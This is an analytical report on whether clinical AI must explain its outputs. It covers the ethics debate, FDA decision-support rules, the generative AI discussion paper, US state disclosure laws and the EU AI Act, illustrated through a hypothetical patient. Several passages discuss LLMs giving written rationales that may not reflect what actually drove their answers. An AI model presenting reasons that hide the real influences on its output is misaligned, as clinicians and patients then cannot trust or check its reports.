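Autonomy includes informed consent, which a patient gives after hearing about the nature and risks of a procedure. A patient doesn't need to know every detail of an MRI scan, but a doctor can tell her how it works in principle and what the risks are. Amann and colleagues say that doctors can't do this for an opaque system. Doctors should at least be able to explain what the system takes in, what it produces, and how it learned from examples.

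But Ruth's doctor could meet that minimum with a black box. She could truthfully say that the program takes in a scan, gives a probability of cancer, and learned to do so from thousands of scans that specialists had labelled. That wouldn't help Ruth decide about the biopsy. She needs to know the chance that the patch is cancer, the risks of the needle and of stopping the tablets, and the likely harm from waiting. The chance of cancer depends on how often the program is right about patients with a recent clot, which an explanation of its reasoning wouldn't tell her.

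Amann and colleagues also point out that a system may be designed for goals the patient doesn't share. A program designed to maximise survival may suit a patient badly if she cares more about avoiding suffering. The developers of Ruth's program had to choose how many false alarms to accept for each cancer it finds. They probably had in mind patients for whom a biopsy is fairly safe, and Ruth might choose differently. This is a good reason to tell patients about the choice, but developers can publish that choice for an opaque model too.

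The argument from responsibility is that a doctor has to answer for a decision without being able to examine part of its basis. Amann and colleagues worry that doctors will follow an opaque system just to avoid blame. Ruth's doctor may think the patch is dead tissue, but if she skips the biopsy and is wrong, the record will show that the software warned her. Most of the physicians interviewed about legal risk described the opposite temptation, to ignore the AI whenever it disagreed with them. An explanation could help with both. If it showed that the program had relied on the patch's uneven edge, which dead tissue can also have, the doctor could record why she discounted the warning. However, she could also defend her decision without an explanation by giving her own reasons, such as the recent clot and the position of the patch.

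Explanations have a clearer use before a system reaches a hospital. Amann and colleagues describe a real counterpart to Ruth's portable X-ray machine. A model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York seemed very good at identifying high-risk patients from their X-rays, but its performance fell sharply elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive care patients. Explanation methods allow developers to find such errors early, because developers have time to examine many images. Jabbour's clinicians had a few minutes and one heat map per patient, and they mostly missed the same kind of clue.

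Amann and colleagues conclude that explainability is an ethical prerequisite for systems that support critical decisions. But they accept that performance alone can be enough where an explanation is impossible, and this exception could cover most of the systems in dispute. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) are more cautious in *To explain or not to explain?*, concluding that explanations can mislead and are not always necessary.

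### Proven accuracy instead

The philosopher Alex John London published the best-known opposing argument in 2019. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes it at length in its review of the dispute. London argues that medicine knows too little about causes to demand explanations from software. Doctors have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades without knowing quite how it works. Theories that seem to explain a treatment can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes much more tissue than other operations, because they believed it made breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it did not.

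London also argues that a less accurate tool harms patients. Suppose an opaque program finds 940 of every 1,000 cancers, and an explainable one finds 900 with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that chooses the explainable program misses 40 more cancers per 1,000, and those patients might reasonably ask how the choice benefited them. The citizens' juries largely shared London's preference for accuracy.

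Ruth's doctor could say, "When this program gives that label, it is right 60 times out of 100." That would be more useful to Ruth than a list of features, provided the figure applies to her. If it came from smokers who attended a screening programme, it could be far too high for someone with a recent clot. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen argue that while drug trial results are often assumed to carry over to other hospitals, a model's performance can drop sharply when it moves to a new one. One program for detecting diabetic eye disease beat expert ophthalmologists during its development, but could not grade many of the images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand.

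Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem with a program's data, and that a clinician can compare a patient with the people in the training data. This works for age or ethnicity if the developer publishes those details. It would work for Ruth only if the documentation mentioned clots or her doctor thought to ask. An explanation of the output probably wouldn't reveal the gap, because a program trained without examples of dead lung tissue would produce a list of the features it associates with tumours.

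The comparison with lithium is also imperfect. A psychiatrist who doesn't know how lithium works still knows why she is prescribing it to this patient. Ruth's doctor doesn't know why the program classified this patch as cancer, even though that classification is the reason for the biopsy. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that medicine should not want more of the ignorance it already has about how some treatments work.

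A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia is a harder case for London's argument. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals had treated them aggressively, so more of them survived. Using its scores to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. London replies that the model was right about the risk of death under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. But an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the danger, because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same aggressive care. The researchers noticed the pattern because they had also built a version whose rules they could read. Without it, they would have needed a trial of the actual decision, which might have harmed some asthma patients.

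London's case depends on a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and Blackman and Veerapen support it with a mathematical argument. Let $A$ be all the algorithms that could do a task, $E$ the explainable ones among them, and $P(f)$ the performance of algorithm $f$. Since $E$ is part of $A$,

$$\max_{f \in E} P(f) \le \max_{f \in A} P(f).$$

The best explainable algorithm can equal the best algorithm overall but never beat it, though this is little help in choosing between real products. Requiring explainability may not reduce performance at all. Hospitals choose between products that developers have built from limited data, and a simpler model can then do better because it is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training set. $P$ also measures only the algorithm's performance, whereas Ruth's care depends on how well her doctor decides after seeing its output. The radiologists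 who saw GPT-4's advice did worse than GPT-4 did by itself.

### Reasons for a single patient

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a different objection in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They accept that explanation methods can be useful for studying how a model behaves in general, but deny that they can justify a single decision. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group argues that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient, and fall back on intuition. If a heat map colours the patch in Ruth's lung red, her doctor will naturally assume that the program responded to the same features the doctor noticed, but it may have responded to the texture at the patch's edge or to the scanner's settings.

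Cinà and colleagues answer that this applies mainly to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, while each item in a patient's record has a clear meaning. If a program had rated Ruth's cancer risk as high because of heavy smoking, and she had never smoked, the doctor would know that something was wrong. They also argue that doctors who notice such errors can report them, so explanations of single cases help to monitor the whole system.

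This is a good answer for factual errors in a record but a weaker one for faulty associations, since feature scores don't show what a model has learned to connect with an item. The methods for images haven't improved enough to overturn the objection either. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still describes them as unstable and limited in how well they match a model's logic.

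Ghassemi's objection and the Mount Sinai example are compatible because a developer can look for a pattern across thousands of heat maps, while a doctor has only one. So the two sides mostly agree that developers should use these methods. They disagree about whether a doctor or patient should get an explanation of each output, and whether a hospital may use a system that can't give one.

### A right to contest

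Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020) that a patient should be able to contest a diagnosis that involved AI, and that a bare right to say "I disagree" is worthless. They list 13 pieces of information that a patient would need to object effectively. The answers in the last column are invented for Ruth.

| What the patient may contest | Information required | Ruth's answers |
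|---|---|---|
| Use of personal data | (1) Types of data; (2) where they came from | One scan, from the emergency department |
| Bias | (3) The training data; (4) who labelled them; (5) which biases someone tested for | Scans from a screening programme; radiologists; age and sex |
| Performance | (6) How well the system performs; (7) how anyone knows; (8) key indicators behind the diagnosis; (9) alternatives and their probabilities; (10) what would lead to a new decision | Right in 60 of 100 such cases; a test on other screening scans; size and uneven edge; dead tissue, 30 percent; shrinkage on a second scan |
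| Division of labour | (11) The AI's part; (12) the health professionals' part; (13) who is responsible | It labelled the patch; a radiologist agreed after seeing the label; the hospital |

Ruth could do a lot with these answers, and none of them require anyone to look inside the model. Items 3 and 7 show that the program learned from and was tested on people unlike her. Item 12 shows that the radiologist didn't judge first, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Item 10 gives her a reason to ask for a second scan.

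Ploug and Holm propose that doctors always tell patients when AI has given advice, but that the rest of the list apply only when a patient objects. Developers and hospitals must then be able to supply the information, and hospitals must train their staff to explain it. In some cases, the patient could also have the hospital check for bias in her own diagnosis, for example by changing some of the input and running the program again. In a later lecture, Holm (2024) added rights to a second opinion and to refuse AI involvement altogether.

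Ploug and Holm say their requirements don't reduce a system's performance, because they demand so little about its inner workings. This is true of 12 items, but item 8, the key input data behind this patient's diagnosis, is the kind of explanation that Ghassemi and colleagues consider unreliable. For that item, a hospital would have to choose an interpretable model, give a doubtful answer, or admit that it doesn't know. Admitting this would do Ruth little harm, since her best objections come from the other items.

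The proposal also has a practical weakness. A patient frightened by hearing the word "cancer" may not object to anything. Patients who know how to challenge a doctor would benefit most. Gerdes (2025) warns of a "double paternalism" in which the doctor follows the software and the patient follows the doctor. The right to contest addresses this only if the doctor encourages patients to use it.

### Where the arguments stand

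Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications from 25 journals over six years and found no consensus on requiring explanation and no trend towards either side. They sorted the arguments into nine themes, including consent, trust, liability and scientific discovery, and paired each argument with a rebuttal. London opposes the requirement, while the philosopher Luciano Floridi supports it. Floridi proposed "explicability" as a fifth principle of medical ethics, but *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings* notes that it could also form part of autonomy, since every medical procedure needs an explanation.

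They conclude that the arguments rule out opaque systems that decide alone, but don't require explanations when a clinician makes the decision. They say many advocates of explanation confuse using an opaque tool with obeying it. They point out that patients already consent to treatment for idiopathic conditions, which have no known cause, and estimate that about half of clinical guideline recommendations rest only on expert opinion.

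The point about obedience is right, but the comparisons are less convincing. A guideline usually comes with its authors' names, a grade for the evidence and some reasoning, so a doctor who doubts a recommendation can check the basis for it. A doctor who calls a condition idiopathic can say which causes she has excluded and how. The program gives Ruth's doctor nothing like this.

Blackman and Veerapen also argue that a doctor who has other information about the case can weigh the program's answer without an explanation, and that a doctor who has none can't judge the explanation either, so it doesn't help her. But many doctors fall between these extremes. An explanation can remind a doctor of something she would recognise but had not thought of, such as the fact that dead lung tissue can have an uneven edge.

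The largest gap in their argument is the assumption that a clinician can make an opaque system safe. They cite research showing that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, and they use it to argue that explanations may not help people catch errors. The same research is an equally good reason not to rely on clinicians to catch those errors without explanations. In the CORA study, physicians who had the right answer gave it up about a third of the time when the system was wrong. Ruth's doctor protects her only to the extent that the doctor would overrule the program when it is wrong, and a hospital can measure that only by testing doctors and software together.

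### What professional bodies ask

In June 2025, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that combines the two sides. *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that, under the policy, explainable tools with safety and efficacy data should be "the expected form" of clinical AI, and exceptions should be "rare and justified". A tool counts as explainable only if its explanation of how it reached its output is "interpretable and actionable by a qualified human". The policy does not accept explainability as a substitute for clinical trials, and it still requires safety and efficacy data for exceptions.

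Under this policy, the tool has to provide the explanation, and a physician or other qualified person interprets it for the patient. An independent third party, such as a regulator or a specialty society, has to judge whether a tool is explainable, so developers can't certify their own products. The AMA adds in a press release that intellectual property doesn't excuse a developer from explaining. The release also cites the report behind the policy, which argued that unexplainable algorithms remove the clinician's training and expertise from the decision. That claim goes too far, since Ruth's doctor can still examine the scan and weigh the risks.

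The association's next step, in 2026, was more modest. Its delegates asked for enough transparency for physicians to make sound decisions, which "may include" the grading of the medical evidence and the data sources (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). This request is more about the evidence for an answer, which source-linked systems can supply, than about how the model reached it. The delegates also want insurers that deny care with the help of AI to give the physician and the patient the tool's clinical logic, sources and version history. That is close to Ploug and Holm's right to contest, applied to a company whose interests may conflict with the patient's.

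The World Health Organization (WHO) published six principles for AI in health in 2021, including one to ensure "transparency, explainability and intelligibility". It wants AI to be understandable to developers, health professionals, patients and regulators, with explanations suited to each audience. It also acknowledges that full explainability may reduce accuracy. Because WHO spreads the duty to explain across many parties, the principle doesn't settle who owes an explanation in a particular case.

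In 2024, WHO issued guidance on large multimodal models, which accept several kinds of input, such as text and images, and include many of today's chatbots. It warned of automation bias and recommended that governments require independent audits after models come into wide use, and that developers design models for well-defined tasks with the necessary accuracy. Most of these recommendations are closer to London's demand for testing than to a demand for explanations. In 2019, the World Medical Association, which represents national physicians' associations, called for medical AI to be transparent and reproducible. It used the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that the technology should support physicians, not replace them.

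### Models that always give a reason

Most of this dispute concerned software like Ruth's program, which gives a label or a score. An LLM that labelled the patch as cancer would also write that it is large, has an uneven edge and sits where tumours can occur. Amann and colleagues want a person to be able to reconstruct why the system made its prediction, and the LLM's written reasons may not allow that. If a hospital accepts any plausible text, the requirement to explain does not exclude any system, but if it insists on a faithful explanation, no current LLM reliably qualifies. The American Medical Association's policy leads to the same problem, because an independent body would have to judge whether the text shows how the model arrived at its output, and there is no accepted way to do that.

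Written reasons also make Ghassemi's objection more serious. In a 2021 *Science* article covered in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Boris Babic and colleagues argued that reasons produced after the fact give only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how a black box works. Fluent text creates that impression more easily than a heat map does. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* describes an example of the danger from before LLMs, in which IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended a chemotherapy drug for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, although doctors use the drug only when it has. Watson supported the advice with a study showing that the drug works.

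London's position is also harder to apply to LLMs. Developers can test a program that reads lung scans on lung scans, but people can ask an LLM about anything, in any words. Proving its accuracy for each use would take an enormous number of tests, and the results might no longer hold after the next update. A hospital could limit an LLM to a few tasks and test those, but it could not do this for the chatbots patients use on their own.

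LLMs make some items on Ploug and Holm's list easier to provide and others harder. An LLM can readily generate diagnoses other than cancer and findings that would change its answer, and the doctor can check both against her own knowledge. Ruth can't rely on it to identify which inputs affected its answer, although her doctor could remove some and ask again. Information about training data and labelling is harder to provide than before, because the companies behind leading models publish little about their data. The model's performance on patches like Ruth's would usually be unknown.

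If Ruth pastes her scan report into a chatbot at home, there may be no doctor involved. Blackman and Veerapen's conclusion then gives little support, because it relies on a clinician who knows the whole case and can overrule the system. Ruth makes the decision alone, but she can't check the medical reasons, and no hospital has a duty to answer her questions about the model.

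## United States law: a clinician must be able to review the basis

American law also relies on a clinician who can overrule the software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of medical devices, provided that a professional can check its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and developers usually need its permission to sell one unless the risk is low. Developers can sell software that falls outside the definition without showing FDA any evidence that it works.

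To fall outside the category, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
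4. Its purpose includes letting that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

All four criteria concern what the software is for, so a developer has to prove that its product enables doctors to check the recommendations, but not that they do check them. The developer also makes the first judgement about whether its product qualifies, because nobody has to apply for the exemption.

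### What the software should show

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the conditions. This guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth condition in other ways. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the doctor four kinds of information:

- what the software is for, who should use it, and for which patients
- which facts about a patient it needs, and how good the data must be
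- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including the general method, the people in the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the particular patient, including any data that are missing or look wrong

This covers much of what clinicians ask for. Ruth's doctor would learn from the third item whether anyone had tested the program on patients with recent surgery.

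FDA illustrates the condition with examples. It doesn't class as a device a program that lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guidelines behind them, shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria, and flags anything missing from the record. Another program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarised its performance, but FDA still classes it as a device, partly because they don't disclose to the doctor what information it takes from the patient's record.

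### The revision of January 2026

FDA published the guidance on January 6, 2026, to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it on January 29. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said it would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". FDA did not invite public comment first.

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that gave the doctor one answer instead of a list counted as a device, which made little sense when only one answer was right. FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

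The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes such software as potentially exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, read the change more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The software still fails the third condition, and FDA is only choosing not to act, a choice it could reverse. Covington, another law firm, notes that FDA doesn't explain how to decide when only one option is appropriate. That decision is especially hard for the developer of a language model, who would have to make it in advance for any case a doctor might type in.

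The second change is that FDA now treats the urgency of a decision mainly as a reason for a product to fail the fourth condition, rather than the third, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The result is much the same for most products. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event can escape regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. FDA has not said where it draws the line between the two.

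FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth condition. Cooley objects that the agency still supports this concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, and that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. The trials with planted errors now support the concern much better. But the physicians in the Pakistani trial were in no hurry and still followed wrong advice, so enough time doesn't ensure that doctors review the basis.

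Gonzalez and Newberger also think that FDA now expects less detailed disclosure than it did in 2022. FDA asks for a summary of the general approach and warns against information overload. That suits clinicians who want a short display and companies that want to protect their methods. Gonzalez and Newberger question whether FDA has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety.

### One tool, a doctor and a patient

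Suppose a company sells hospitals an LLM that searches guidelines and answers questions about patients, citing its sources. An emergency doctor uses it to find out why a patient, Ruth, is breathless. Three months later, a doctor at the follow-up clinic asks it whether Ruth should stop her blood thinner. That evening, Ruth asks it the same question at home.

| Condition | Emergency department | Follow-up clinic | Ruth at home |
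|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met if the doctor types in the X-ray report, but not if she uploads the X-ray | Met | Met |
| 2. Medical information | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Met by a ranked list, but not by "pulmonary embolism" alone | Met by a list of options | Not met |
| 4. Independent review | Not met, because the decision is urgent | Depends on what the tool shows | Not met |

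In the emergency department, pneumonia is still possible, so the new leniency towards single recommendations wouldn't apply. The developer could satisfy the third condition by showing a differential diagnosis, but radiologists repeated the model's mistakes most often when they saw that format.

It is uncertain whether any LLM meets the second condition. FDA counts guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and similar information as medical information if they are independently verified. The passages the tool retrieves would qualify, but the mass of text in the model's training data would not, and nobody can say how much of an answer comes from each.

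Software that gives the clinic doctor and Ruth the same answer may be exempt from device regulation when the doctor uses it, but not when Ruth does. FDA says that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. That rule makes sense, since Ruth can't judge whether a guideline passage applies to her.

In practice, the rule may not protect her much. FDA leaves some low-risk patient software alone under separate policies, and Covington notes that the new guidance doesn't discuss health chatbots or symptom checkers. A general chatbot's maker can also say that its product is not for medical use. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies not to rely on such statements alone and to consider what the tool realistically tells people.

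### Whether a rationale or a citation is enough

The clinic doctor's case depends on what "basis" means. It could mean the medical grounds for a recommendation, such as the guideline that supports three months of treatment, or whatever led the software to make the recommendation. The two are the same in FDA's kidney example, because the program applies the guideline and then shows it, and they were the same for MYCIN. For an LLM they can differ, and neither Congress nor FDA has said which meaning applies.

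A written rationale could meet the condition on the first reading if the doctor can check each step, but it can't be enough by itself on the second, because the model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. FDA comes closest to the second reading when it says doctors should be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. But it asks only for the inputs and the general method, not for proof of which inputs mattered. A tool could list the triage code among its inputs, give a rationale that omits the code's influence, and still do most of what FDA recommends.

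A citation does better, because FDA wants developers to identify the sources behind a recommendation, including the date or version of a guideline. If the tool also showed which of Ruth's details matched the guideline's criteria, it would closely resemble the kidney example. However, FDA sets no minimum for how often the cited passage must support the claim, and that rate varies widely between models.

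FDA also recommends providing information that rationales and citations don't contain, such as who was in the training data and how the tool performed in clinical studies. A hospital vendor could test its own product and publish the results, but it may know little about the data behind a model it licenses from another company. Under a strict reading of the guidance, a rationale with good citations is therefore necessary for an LLM but not sufficient. Under a lenient one, FDA's list is only a recommendation, and a doctor with the guideline open has enough basis to review the LLM's advice.

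The lenient reading is risky because, under the exemption, a developer that shows the basis of its recommendations may not have to prove to FDA that they are accurate. The American Medical Association's policy normally calls for both the basis and proof of accuracy. The exemption works only if doctors catch mistakes, but the physicians who used CORA often abandoned a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

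### The discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, FDA asked for public comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including LLMs. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither final nor draft guidance, and FDA takes no position on whether existing law would allow the ideas in it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that formal policy could be years away and that FDA leaves open which generative AI tools are devices.

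FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: information that doesn't direct anyone, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the agency's examples of how risk varies. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only produces text. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

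FDA says that adding "talk to your doctor" to a chatbot's advice may not make it any less directive. It recognises that a conversation can begin with general information and drift towards instructions. It asks whether tools for patients are riskier because patients are less able to judge the output, and whether the same applies to generalists using a tool meant for specialists. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA connects users' ability to judge the output to the fourth condition, since only a user with enough clinical knowledge can review a recommendation independently. Such knowledge would also be a better test than a professional licence, because many clinicians consult these tools about fields other than their own, where they may lack it.

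### Testing software like a doctor

FDA is considering evaluating generative AI in a way similar to how doctors are evaluated, because a tool that accepts any question can produce far too many answers to check every one. Medical schools and licensing boards test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and skills, then watch the doctor practise under supervision.

The first step would be to benchmark the finished product as well as the model inside it. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including whether the device detects emergencies, stays within its intended use, detects when its answers are uncertain, calculates doses correctly, and performs equally well for different groups. Testers would repeat questions, reword them and change the order of the information. The second step would be to confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. The options range from running the tool on old patient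 records, through "shadow" use, in which a hospital records the outputs but does not use them in care, to a clinical trial. FDA says not every device would need a trial. For questions without a single right answer, it suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician.

These tests would address several needs that explanations don't meet. Testing uncertainty helps show how far to rely on a particular answer, and testing by group helps show whether patients receive equal care. But none of the ten areas, as Innolitics describes them, covers whether the reasons a device gives are the ones that produced its answer. Rewording a question might expose a hidden influence by accident. FDA could test for this directly by planting a cue, such as the triage code, which would require no new technology.

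FDA's transparency proposals would mostly inform FDA. Many devices use a model from another company, and their makers may know little about how that company trained or tested it. Under one proposal, the company could voluntarily send FDA a confidential file on the model's training data, known failures, performance by subgroup and plans for updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications without seeing it. This would help FDA's reviewers find problems such as a lack of post-surgical patients in the tests, but neither Ruth nor her doctor would see the file. FDA acknowledges that the companies have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

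FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmark tests and independent clinicians' reviews of samples. Monitoring is especially useful for LLMs because the company behind the underlying model may update it at any time. Innolitics strongly supports this exchange, partly because it would spare companies the cost of studies before they have revenue. But patients would bear more risk while the evidence accumulated. Lenz notes that FDA has offered similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

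### Comments and accountability

More than 500 comments had come in when RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its article *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that they came from patients, providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supports the two axes but says FDA needs objective criteria for placing a device on them. Otherwise, companies could describe similar products differently, or design products to stay just inside a lower category. It also objects to testing "competency", because the word implies general, human-like ability, and would prefer tests of specific tasks. Lenz is also doubtful about the terms, since the two steps amount to the verification and validation that device makers already carry out.

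The Chamber also argues that FDA should not presume a tool to be riskier because patients use it. It says risk should depend on whether adequate safeguards apply to the output before it influences a clinical decision, and it counts a qualified human reviewer and the urgency of the case among the relevant factors. An LLM that helps Ruth prepare questions for her appointment is safer than one that tells her to stop her tablets, but the same chatbot may do both in one conversation. It would be safer to presume higher risk and let developers show that their safeguards work than to do the reverse.

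Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong for anything only the maker can know, such as the training data or a recent change to the model. It is weaker when a doctor uses a tool for something its maker warned against or ignores a citation that plainly contradicts the tool's advice.

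Provider groups' request to shift responsibility from clinicians to developers also conflicts with the reasoning behind the exemption. Under the Cures Act, software avoids device regulation because the doctor is supposed to rely on her own judgement. If the advice is wrong, a developer can point out that it designed the tool for a professional to review. Even if FDA agreed to the request, its rules would still cover only devices, so nothing would change for the exempt tools that doctors use for everyday questions. FDA has asked how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should divide the work of monitoring, but malpractice claims fall mostly under state law.

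### A pilot without prior authorisation

Some companies may not have to wait for a new policy. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), apparently based on a STAT article, reports that Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind will offer products to patients without standard marketing authorisation and send FDA data on how they perform. Critics say the companies are largely setting their own safety limits. MedTech Dive also names Limbic as a participant and says it provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

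The description matches TEMPO, a pilot that FDA announced in December 2025. FDA said that, while manufacturers collect data, it would not enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, for selected digital devices used in a Medicare programme for chronic conditions. It planned to accept about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. The pilot is a small experiment in replacing evidence before sale with monitoring, not a general route to market. It matters for explanation because the patient may have no clinician present to review each answer.

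LLM products can also reach the market through ordinary FDA clearance. According to Innolitics, FDA cleared one called UpDoc in December 2025. Its language model conducts the conversation, but a fixed protocol makes the decisions and a clinician supervises. This largely avoids the problem of unfaithful reasons, because a doctor can read the protocol much as MYCIN's users could read its rules.

### Source attributes in health records

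A separate federal rule covers decision support inside electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which certifies record systems, finalised it in December 2023, and the relevant part took effect in January 2025. Certified systems must let users see "source attributes", which are facts about where a recommendation came from. There are 13 for a guideline-based tool, including the citation and who paid for the work, and 31 for a predictive tool, including its purpose, uses to avoid, input features, training data, fairness tests, and performance in outside tests.

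The definition of a predictive tool is broad enough to cover an LLM that recommends a diagnosis. If the clot program in Ruth's hospital came with the record system, her doctor could look up whether its developers had tested it on outside data. The rule therefore addresses clinicians' need for evidence on similar patients more directly than any explanation does. However, the doctor could not learn from this information why the program gave a particular answer, and the rule does not cover a chatbot on the doctor's phone.

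In December 2025, the same office proposed removing the AI source attributes, which it calls "model cards", as part of a wider cut in certification requirements. The proposal takes effect only if a final rule adopts it, so a hospital that relies on this information needs to check whether one has, and may want to require the disclosure in its contracts.

### Telling patients

Most Americans want to know when AI plays a part in their care, and some states now require it. Their laws differ in what triggers the duty:

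- **California:** Since January 2025, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health must say so and explain how to reach a human. They need not do this if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Since January 2026, a second law has barred AI products from implying that they are licensed professionals.
- **Texas:** Since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must tell the patient and review the records the AI creates. A broader law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI use no later than the date of the service or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible.
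- **Utah:** Licensed professionals must disclose generative AI in high-risk interactions, which can include those that involve health data or medical advice.

If Ruth's doctor asks an LLM about her breathlessness and then explains the diagnosis in person, the Texas laws require disclosure but California's message law does not. California's exception rests on the same assumption as the Cures Act, that a professional's review makes the AI's role less important. Patients who want the doctor to judge first may disagree, because a doctor can review a message without first forming her own opinion.

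Ruth would have to ask why the model gave its answer, how often it is right about patients like her, and whether the doctor reached a view before seeing that answer, because none of these duties requires anyone to tell her.

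## European and British law: transparency, oversight and a right to an explanation

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, predict, monitor or treat disease, even if a doctor can check its recommendations. The EU Court of Justice had already ruled in 2017 that a program for prescribers was a device because it used the patient's own data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. A plain search engine for guidelines is not a device, but an LLM that reads Ruth's findings and suggests embolism is one if its maker sells it for that purpose.

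### From medical device to high-risk AI

Rule 11 of the MDR classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment normally belongs in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A program that diagnoses breathless patients could well be in class III, because a missed embolism can be fatal. In all three classes, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices.

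The need for that certificate also brings the software under the strictest part of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify AI as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by a listed law such as the MDR, and that product needs third-party assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI medical devices, including clinical decision support, are therefore high-risk. Only a narrow group of devices that makers can certify themselves may fall outside this category.

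General chatbots mostly fall outside these rules too, because their makers don't declare a medical purpose. The European Commission looks for the purpose in the instructions, technical documents and sales material, so a disclaimer won't exempt a company whose advertisements promise diagnoses. A hospital that tells its staff to diagnose with an ordinary chatbot may take on the maker's duties, since the AI Act treats anyone who gives an AI system a new, high-risk purpose as its provider.

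### What makers must tell hospitals

Article 13 of the AI Act covers transparency. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, a page with the text as amended in July 2026, makers must design a high-risk system so that the hospital can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply instructions that include:

- the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, and anything known or foreseeable that could reduce it
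- foreseeable risks to health, including from misuse that the maker could predict
- performance for particular groups of people, when appropriate
- relevant facts about the training and test data, when appropriate
- the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, where applicable

Most of this addresses the clinicians' first need, which is evidence about patients like their own. If the maker of Ruth's program knew that it performed poorly for patients who had recently had surgery, the maker would have to say so. The last item requires a maker to describe any explanation features its system has, but the words "where applicable" suggest that a system need not have any.

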